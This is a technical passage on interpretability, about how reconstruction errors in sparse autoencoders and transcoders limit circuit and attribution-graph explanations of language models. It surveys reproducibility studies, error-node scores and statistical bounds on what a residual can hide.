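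An extra condition can select one of these solutions, much as the orthogonality conditions do in functional ANOVA. Delisle and Tan show that the sum of the feature strengths is smallest when one feature points along the signal. In the example, the sum would be 1 instead of 10. They added a penalty on this sum to SAEs for GPT-2 and ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the loss. Among the top 50, the share with a counterpart in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Over the whole dictionary, the share rose only from 46% to 57%.

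Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different features for the same input. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the other two. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that a perfectly reproducible dictionary leaves the feature strengths undetermined.

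They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must have nearly the same features and strengths, apart from order and sign, if their errors are close to zero, their features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and their dictionaries roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This must hold for the combinations of features formed by pooling the active features of any two activations. The cancelling pair above fails badly, since ‖z‖² is 50 and the reconstruction's squared length is 1.

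Real SAEs are far from meeting the conditions of this theorem. Nelson and colleagues trained each of four SAE designs several times on Pythia-160M. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from two runs. The last column is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
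|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty for distorting length | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The design with the smallest error was the least reproducible. The same design was almost perfectly reproducible (an overlap of 0.997) on artificial data with a known dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of training on real activations. The difference could also mean that real activations have no single sparse description.

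### How often features recur across training runs

Reconstruction usually becomes accurate long before separate training runs agree on the features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the training data (epochs), but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at a similarity of 0.73. That is 2.44 times the similarity of random dictionaries, which score about 0.30 because the measure pairs each direction with its closest match. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random level.

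More training data makes SAE features more consistent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE, and this rose to 29% with 50 million tokens. They prove that features converge with more data under four assumptions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training problem have the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data cannot produce a unique one.

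Features that recur across training runs tend to matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable features, which rarely recurred, barely affected reconstruction or next-token loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

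The 75% figure depends on a lenient definition that counts two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows their directions to be up to 46 degrees apart.

Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this, even though the most important features in their five models recurred less often than random ones. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. But the top 50 are a tiny part of the dictionary, and across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 to 0.19. The top features without a match mostly rebuild the direction that massive activations dominate, which is close to the one-dimensional signal in the proof. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models, compared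 with 44 to 68% of the whole dictionary.

A feature that does not recur across training runs can still support a causal claim, since adding its direction to an activation has the same effect whichever run produced it. But the claim that the model's computation uses this feature as a unit is much weaker if another equally accurate SAE divides the same activations differently.

One response is to make claims about groups of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces, even though their individual directions differ. A fixed subspace also suits functional ANOVA better than a set of features does. If P projects an activation x onto the subspace, the two inputs are Px and x − Px, and neither determines the other unless the activations themselves have an exact dependence. If the inputs have a suitable density,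 functional ANOVA gives unique effects for the subspace, the rest of the activation and their interaction.

Comparing subspaces is less precise than comparing individual features. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively span about 450 to 500 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces that large would overlap heavily by chance. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap between runs for the subspaces of features that partly align with the dominant direction. On a scale where 1 means identical, it was 0.68 in GPT-2, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. In Pythia-6.9B, where the subspaces took up much less of the activation, it was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for random subspaces.

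## What does a circuit explain when error nodes carry part of the effect?

Researchers usually present a claim about a mechanism as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose arrows show which parts influence which. When the nodes are features, the graph must also include the reconstruction errors, because later layers take both as input.

### Circuits built from SAE features

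In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and multilayer perceptron (MLP) outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They rewrote each activation as features plus an error, and made each feature and each error a node. An error node stands for the whole error vector of one SAE at one token.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two verbs. To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues paired each sentence with one whose subject had the other number ("The athletes that the managers like") and estimated each node's indirect effect:

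IE(a) = m(original sentence, with node a set to its value in the other sentence) − m(original sentence)

Rerunning the model for every node would take too long, so they used gradients:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_other − a_original)

A slower, more accurate version adds up gradients from ten points between the two values. Any node whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold enters the circuit, whether it is a feature or an error node, and a similar rule selects the arrows.

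To test a circuit C, they replaced every node outside it with its average value over the dataset, which is called mean ablation, and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. They also calculated the same score for everything except the circuit, a test they call completeness. This second score should ideally be 0.

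Across four kinds of sentence, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, but they relied on error nodes to do so. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

The node counts also make these circuits look simpler than they are, because a feature contributes one number while an error node in Pythia-70M contains 512. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare these circuits with circuits of single neurons.

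The paper describes in detail one circuit for sentences with a relative clause. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb. This algorithm is plausible and readable, but the circuit has 86 nodes, including error nodes, and a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

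### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a different method at Anthropic. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so they imitate a computation instead of describing a state. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

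ŷ(layer L) = Σ W(l → L) · a(layer l), summed over all layers l up to L

Here a holds the feature activations at a layer, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its most likely next token differed from the original model's on 50% of prompts, because modest errors at each layer accumulated. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

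To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They run the original model, record the error y − ŷ at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the divisors that rescale the residual stream. The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

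With these parts fixed, the total input to a feature t, before its activation threshold, is a plain sum:

input to t = Σ a_s · w(s → t)

Each term is an arrow in an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method measures the errors without explaining what produced them. If the transcoder misses the part of the MLP output that identifies a city's state, the graph can show that this part influences the answer but not how the city's name produced it.

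### How much influence starts at error nodes

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both start by taking the absolute value of every arrow and scaling the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define the scores as follows:

- Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for those that influence the answer more. (This differs from the completeness test for SAE circuits, where lower is better.)
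- Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without starting at an error node.

Suppose a token leads to feature A, A to B, B to C, and C to the answer, and A, B, C and the answer each receive 10% of their input from errors. Completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the influence on the answer traces back to the token. A graph can therefore explain most of each step but much less of the whole chain.

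| Transcoder | Language model | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Four cross-layer designs, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |

In the best of these graphs, nearly 40% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. As with SAEs, the size of the error doesn't reliably predict its effect. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, the design with the largest error (an FVU of 32%) had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more readable paths.

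Measuring influence by absolute value can make the features look more important than they are. Suppose the answer receives +4 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. The features account for 89% of the total absolute influence, but they cancel, so the entire net effect comes from the error node.

The scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers keep. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting. The simplified diagrams in their case studies show even fewer nodes, and the team chose not to score them.

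On some prompts, error nodes hide almost everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who built an open-source library for making these graphs, likewise warn in *circuit-tracer* that a graph dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms.

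A graph with a low share of errors can still omit the important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because attention selected the right option and the method takes attention patterns as given. Neither score counts this omission, because it does not appear as an error node.

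### Why matching outputs do not show matching mechanisms

A local replacement model matches the original model exactly by construction. It would match even if the transcoder always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP outputs.

Even with a better transcoder, an error node is guaranteed to give the right correction only on the prompt it was computed from. Suppose part of an MLP computes x², and the transcoder has learned 2x. On a prompt where x = 3, the true output is 9 and the transcoder predicts 6, so the error node holds 3. The local replacement model then computes 2x + 3, which is correct at x = 3. If an experimenter raises x to 4, the replacement model gives 11 while the MLP gives 16. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the replacement model and the original model behave identically only on the given input, because the error terms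 are specific to it.

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute its outputs differently from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer had a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains this chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

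They therefore tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which features affect which.

A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The match got much worse over the following layers, probably in part because the local replacement model keeps its error nodes constant while the original model's MLPs respond to the disturbance.

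Individual case studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention stays fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct arrow between two features, because the arrow and the intervention measure the same linear effect. Only the later, indirect effects test the graph. The team also usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Such experiments can show that a group of features pushes the answer in the expected direction, but they do not confirm every arrow.

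Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested the mechanism more directly by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian of a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of this similarity came from features that closely resembled a single MLP neuron. The remaining features helped to reconstruct the output, but their similarity was only about 0.05.

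This comparison covers only small changes and transcoders trained on one layer at a time. Still, it shows that a feature can reduce the error, and so improve a graph's scores, without responding to its input as the MLP does.

### What happened when a team removed the error nodes

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, investigated what error nodes contribute to subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. The team used prompts of the form "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should give "go" a higher probability than "goes". In an existing circuit for this task, error nodes in successive layers were strongly connected, and the team suspected that they fed into a "plural subject" feature in layer 18.

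The team's hypothesis was cross-layer superposition, an idea from researchers at Anthropic in which several layers together build up the representation of one concept. The partial representations may not match any direction that a single-layer SAE learns, so they end up in its error until a later layer completes the representation.

Before testing this, the team found that the faithfulness score is unreliable when the full model hardly prefers either verb, because the score's denominator, m(M) − m(∅), is then close to zero. For example, if m is 0.6 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully averaged one and 1.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 1.0/0.1 = 10. The team therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model scored the right verb more than 4 above the wrong one.

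Filtering lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so few prompts scored near the average. The filter also limits the findings to sentences on which the model is confident.

The main experiment had two steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, replace the residual-stream errors with their averages in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13.
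2. Leave those errors averaged, but return about 25 of the most influential features in the layers around 18 and 19 to their original values. Faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant.

Most of the errors' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through a small set of later features. Recovery gives the hypothesis only modest support, although failure to recover would have counted strongly against it. The restored features probably already indicate whether the subject is plural, so restoring them gives the model most of the answer, however it normally works that out.

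At least three other explanations fit the results:

- The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. The team doubts this, because SAEs in about a dozen consecutive layers would all have to miss features for a very common grammatical task.
- They may contain older, redundant mechanisms that the model never discarded. In that case, it is surprising that removing them does so much damage.
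- Removing the errors may put the model in an unnatural state, so that later layers fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. But replacing an error with its value from the paired sentence pushes the model towards the other verb, so the errors must carry some information about the prompt. Both effects may be present.

Setting the errors to zero should disturb the model more than setting them to their average, and it did when the team ablated the errors of a few neighbouring layers. But the opposite happened in the restoration experiment. With the errors set to zero, returning 100 features in layers 16 to 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to 1.0. The team found this counterintuitive and did not explain it. Until someone does, the size of the recovery is hard to interpret, because it depends on the replacement value, which the hypothesis does not cover.

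The team describes the work as preliminary. Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated part, which may hide some effects. The team also planned a more direct test with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once and might recognise a partly built concept. It did not complete the test because too many of the crosscoders' features never became active.

### Circuits made of neurons

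One way to avoid reconstruction errors is to use the model's own neurons as nodes. An MLP's output is exactly W_down h, where h is the vector of neuron activations, so the neurons account for the whole output.

Neurons had seemed a poor choice because too many were needed. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, it took about 1,500 to explain half of the model's performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong units, the entries of the output W_down h instead of those of h. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement. They evaluated the circuits on the original model.

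These circuits are harder to read. To study how a chat version of the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way, but doing the same to the sixth, "state", did not change the top answer.

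The experiment supports causal claims about the five groups, but it doesn't explain the whole mechanism. The 234 neurons it leaves unexplained are now the residual. Each is a known part of the model that someone could study, whereas an error node has no parts to inspect. The number of connections is also daunting, since it took about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A follow-up by the same team, *ADAG* (2026), groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically.

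Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations were harder to interpret. Transcoders were also much better at picking out specific phrases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

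A circuit that keeps every neuron is exact but unwieldy. Keeping only the strongest neurons in each layer can make it small enough to read, but brings back a reconstruction error. In Gemma 3 4B, this error was initially larger than the total variance of the output. With a linear map trained to correct it, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they still left more of the output's variance unexplained. Graphs made from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than those made from the Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those made from TopK transcoders.

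### Faithful but incomplete circuits

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still omit some of its causes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In their example, B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and the output is B₁ + B₂. With all four inputs on, a circuit made of A₁, A₂ and A₃ gives the right output, so it is fully faithful. But removing these three inputs from the model leaves B₂ on, because A₄, which the circuit omits, is a backup for A₃.

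Most methods find circuits by noising, which means starting from a normal run and disrupting one connection at a time. Disrupting either A₃ or A₄ alone changes nothing because the other compensates. A method that tests each connection separately may discard both, while one that removes connections as it goes discards the first it tests and keeps the other.

Denoising starts from a disrupted run and restores one connection at a time. It finds both inputs of an OR gate but can miss those of an AND gate, since restoring one input alone has no effect. Chen and colleagues combine denoising with noising. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both adds its own contribution.

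The same reasoning applies when one of the two inputs is a readable feature and the other is an error node. Suppose both are on in a normal run:

| How feature and error combine | Faithfulness of the feature alone (ideally 1) | Faithfulness of what remains without the feature (ideally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of equal parts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR case, the readable circuit passes the faithfulness test, and the error node seems irrelevant because removing it changes nothing. Only the second test shows that the error could produce the behaviour by itself. In the AND case, the circuit appears to do perfectly on the second test, but the feature has no effect without the error.

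A single percentage for the error's contribution cannot distinguish AND, where the output needs both the feature and the error, from OR, where either is enough. The two have the same main effects when the feature and the error are independent and each is on half the time.

Marks and colleagues tested circuit nodes and SAE errors separately in Pythia-70M. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every SAE error left in place, so the errors alone could not make up for the missing features. Removing the residual-stream errors also did severe damage. The model seems to need both features and errors, which is more like AND than OR. If so, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. However, some of the damage from removing errors may come from unnatural activations, which would make the errors look more necessary than they are.

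### What a circuit claim should report

Anyone who claims that a set of features explains a behaviour should report the following about the error nodes:

- **Their share of the influence in the graph that readers see.** Scores for the full graph do not apply to a diagram with a tenth of the nodes.
- **Faithfulness with the errors present and with them ablated.** The first figure alone may give the features credit for work that the errors do.
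- **What remains when someone ablates the named features and leaves the errors in place.** This is the test for a backup.
- **The layers and tokens of the largest error nodes.** A large error near the answer can cut off everything that happened before it, while one on an unimportant word may matter little.
- **The replacement value, the choice of prompts and the spread of scores.** In the Gemma 2 2B experiments, each of these changed the picture.
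- **Indirect effects in the original model.** The output of a local replacement model provides no evidence, because its error nodes guarantee the match.

These figures limit how strongly a researcher can word a claim. The 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M has a faithfulness of 0.21 and includes error nodes, so a researcher can reasonably claim that the model uses the circuit's features to match verb and subject, but not that they are the whole mechanism. For the scrambled malware request, a researcher could still suppress certain features to show that they cause the refusal, but could not say how the model recognised the request as harmful.

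## How can one bound what a residual hides?

Scores for error nodes measure how much the residual contributed on the tested prompts. A bound is stronger because it limits how much the residual can change the output, or how often the change can exceed a given amount. Some bounds require only the length of the error, while others require a sample of text, a regression model or a partial understanding of the weights.

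### Bounds from length alone

Suppose a later layer reads one number from the activation by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding the results. That number is w · x = w · x̂ + w · e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the second part:

|w · e| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e‖

In the small SAE example at the start, the error was (0, 0, 1), which has length 1. For the weights (1, −1, 2), the bound is 2.45 and the error contributes 2. For the weights (1, −1, 0), the bound is 1.41 and the error contributes nothing.

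Anyone who knows w can calculate w · e directly, so the bound matters mainly when the weights are unknown or the rest of the network is too complicated to follow. A Lipschitz constant K extends it to a whole network F. This constant limits how much F can magnify the distance between any two inputs, so

|F(x) − F(x̂)| ≤ K · ‖e‖

Let F be the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens. If F is 3 when the model runs on the reconstruction, and K · ‖e‖ is 2, then restoring the error cannot change which token scores higher.

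The root-mean-square length of the error e is √FVU times the spread of the activations, meaning their root-mean-square distance from the average activation. Even an FVU of 0.1 leaves a typical error about a third as long as the spread, since √0.1 is about 0.32.

The bound is usually very loose in a space with many dimensions. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. If their variance were the same in every direction, a readout with weights of length 1 would have a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48 of the spread, or 0.021. Under the bound, the error could shift this readout by as much as 0.32, 15 times that standard deviation. An error with no preferred direction would typically shift it by only 0.0066.

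Depth makes the bound looser still. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) follows an error from layer to layer with the rule

error after layer l ≤ K_l · (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

Suppose the error starts at 0.1, and every layer has K = 2 and adds a new error of 0.1. After ten layers the limit is about 205. The real error would probably be far smaller, because the rule assumes that every layer magnifies every error in the worst possible direction, which layers seldom do.

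### Bounds from averages

With a sample of text, a researcher can measure how much the error varies in each direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the error, and let λ be the variance along the direction in which the error varies most. For any readout,

Var(w · e) = wᵀΣw ≤ λ · ‖w‖²

If that direction holds 5% of the error's variance and FVU is 0.1, the error in any readout with weights of length 1 has a standard deviation of at most √0.05 × 0.32 = 0.07 of the spread, less than a quarter of the limit from length alone.

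Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a limit on how often the residual can be large. For a residual r that averages zero,

P(|r| ≥ t) ≤ Var(r) / t²

Suppose r accounts for 5% of the output's variance, which is its Sobol index when the inputs are independent. Then r can exceed one standard deviation of the output on at most 5% of inputs, and half a standard deviation on at most 20%.

This limit is sometimes nearly exact. In the earlier AND example, where each input is 1 with probability 0.9, the interaction has a variance of 0.0081 and reaches 0.81 only at (0, 0). Chebyshev's inequality limits values that large to at most 0.0081/0.81² = 1.2% of inputs, and the actual share is 1%. But the inequality doesn't identify these inputs, and they may be the ones that matter most.

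### How a rare concept escapes an average

Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000. When it does, the SAE misses a component whose squared length is a tenth of the total variance. Its contribution to FVU is

(1/100,000) × 0.1 = 0.000001

An FVU of 0.1 would become 0.100001. A residual with an FVU of 0.1 could contain 100,000 different concepts of this kind, with an average of one per token.

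The language model could still read such a concept easily. The missing component's length is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times the spread. If ordinary activations vary equally in all 2,304 directions, that is about 15 standard deviations along the concept's own direction. The bound from length alone is exact in this case, though it was very loose for typical tokens.

A larger sample hardly helps if the researcher looks only at the average error. Suppose the squared error varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05 times the total variance. With a million independent tokens, the standard error of FVU is 0.00005, or 50 times the concept's contribution. Reducing the standard error to the size of the contribution would take 2.5 billion tokens.

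Looking for tokens with unusually large errors is not much better. The concept would appear on about ten of the million tokens and raise their squared error from around 0.1 to around 0.2 times the total variance, which is two standard deviations above the mean. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, about 23,000 other tokens have errors at least as large.

Testing directly for a specified event gives a cleaner limit. If the event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no occurrences. The limit holds regardless of the size of the event's effect, but the researcher must choose the event in advance. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so the required number of tokens is higher.

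### Bounds on a coefficient

When we regress the output on a feature's activation, the error left out of the regression can distort the slope. Social scientists have the same problem when a survey lacks a variable that matters. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) work out how strong the missing variable would have to be to overturn a result.

Let Y be the outcome, D the variable of interest and Z the missing variable. Leaving Z out changes the slope of D by

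bias = impact × imbalance

The impact is the difference in Y per unit of Z when D stays the same. The imbalance is the difference in Z per unit of D. Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace from 0 to 1. A sceptic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to have lived in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by 0.097/0.25, or about 0.39, to account for the whole effect. Readers can then judge whether such a large difference within a small village is plausible.

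Cinelli and Hazlett also express the bias in shares of variance, which removes the units:

|bias| = √[R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)] × sd(Y given D) / sd(D)

R²_D is the share of D's variance that Z explains. R²_Y is the share of the variance in Y left unexplained by D that Z explains. If the regression includes other variables, every quantity refers to the variance those variables leave unexplained.

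For routine reporting, they propose a robustness value:

RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f² = R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of Y's variance that D explains. If R²_Y and R²_D are both below RV, the missing variable cannot reduce the slope to zero. When D explains 10% of the variance, for example, RV is 0.28.

To apply this to an SAE, let D be a feature's activation, Y the model's output and Z whatever the later layers read from the error. Suppose for simplicity that the output depends on a single activation and that all effects are linear. Once the regression includes the other features, the only remaining source of variation in the output is the error, so R²_Y is 1. The robustness value is then no help, because it requires both shares to be small. Cinelli and Hazlett cover this extreme case too. With R²_Y at 1, the slope is certain to keep its sign if

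R²_D < R²

The error must predict the feature less well than the feature predicts the output. Unlike a variable missing from a survey, the error is available on every token, so one can regress the feature on the whole error vector to find the largest R²_D possible for any linear readout of the error.

In the earlier example, y = z + e and e = 0.5z + u, where z and u have variances 1 and 0.25. The regression slope is 1.5, R² is 0.9 and R²_D is 0.5. The formula limits the bias to √(0.5/0.5) × 0.5 = 0.5, so the effect of editing z with e held fixed lies between 1 and 2. The true effect is 1. Most features explain far less of the output than this one. If a feature explains 2% of the output's variance, the guarantee disappears as soon as the error predicts 2% of the feature's variance.

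The guarantee also fails if later layers read the error nonlinearly. An SAE that returned only 90% of a feature's strength left an error from which one could calculate the feature exactly. A nonlinear readout of that error can therefore have an R²_D of 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis beyond linear regression, and *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) bounds a correlation in a similar way without assuming a linear model. Both use nonlinear versions of R², so neither gives a useful bound when the error determines the feature.

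Analysts often argue that a missing variable is unlikely to be stronger than some variable they have measured. *sensemakr*, a software guide by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, turns this argument into a formula that gives an upper limit on the bias from a missing variable k times as strong as a measured one. The limit covers only the part of the missing variable that the measured ones do not linearly predict. This matters for SAEs because the other features in the regression come from the same activation as the error and usually correlate with it. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier sensitivity methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the measured and missing variables correlate.

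Researchers who can edit the model should measure the effect instead of bounding it. The coefficient bound is more useful to someone who can access only recorded activations and outputs, such as an outside auditor.

### Proofs that assume the worst about unexplained parts

An explanation of the weights can support a much firmer guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

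One can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A compact proof gives a guarantee with far less computation by using an explanation of how the model works. Here the explanation is that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The proof assumes the most damaging values for every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. It counts an input as correct only if the model would still give the right answer with those values, so it may count some inputs as wrong that the model in fact gets right. The result is a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

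The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that a model that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers is also right on the full sequence, so they only need to check combinations of three numbers instead of all combinations of four. With further shortcuts, they check only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest.

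| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 0.999 | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Check two numbers at a time, with the full explanation | 0.70 | 2 million |
| The same, without separating out averages | 0.35 | 2 million |
| Simplify a minor path and bound its error crudely | 0.000003 | 2 million |

The models are the same in every row, so the guarantee falls only because of what the proof leaves out. The last row concerns the direct path, which carries information around the attention head. Even though this path contributes almost nothing to the models' answers, the guarantee nearly vanishes when the proof replaces it with a simple approximation and bounds the residual difference crudely.

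Separating out averages doubles the guarantee from 0.35 to 0.70. To see why, suppose a score is f(y) + g(y, z), where y is 0 or 1. Let f be 5y, and let g be −5y plus a term in z that stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The 5y and −5y cancel, so the score is never below −0.1. But adding the lowest values of f and g gives 0 − 5.1 = −5.1, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g. Moving the average of g over z into f, a step called purification, makes the cancellation happen within f and gives the correct lower limit of −0.1. Purification leaves less in the residual, so assuming the worst case for the residual loosens the bound less.

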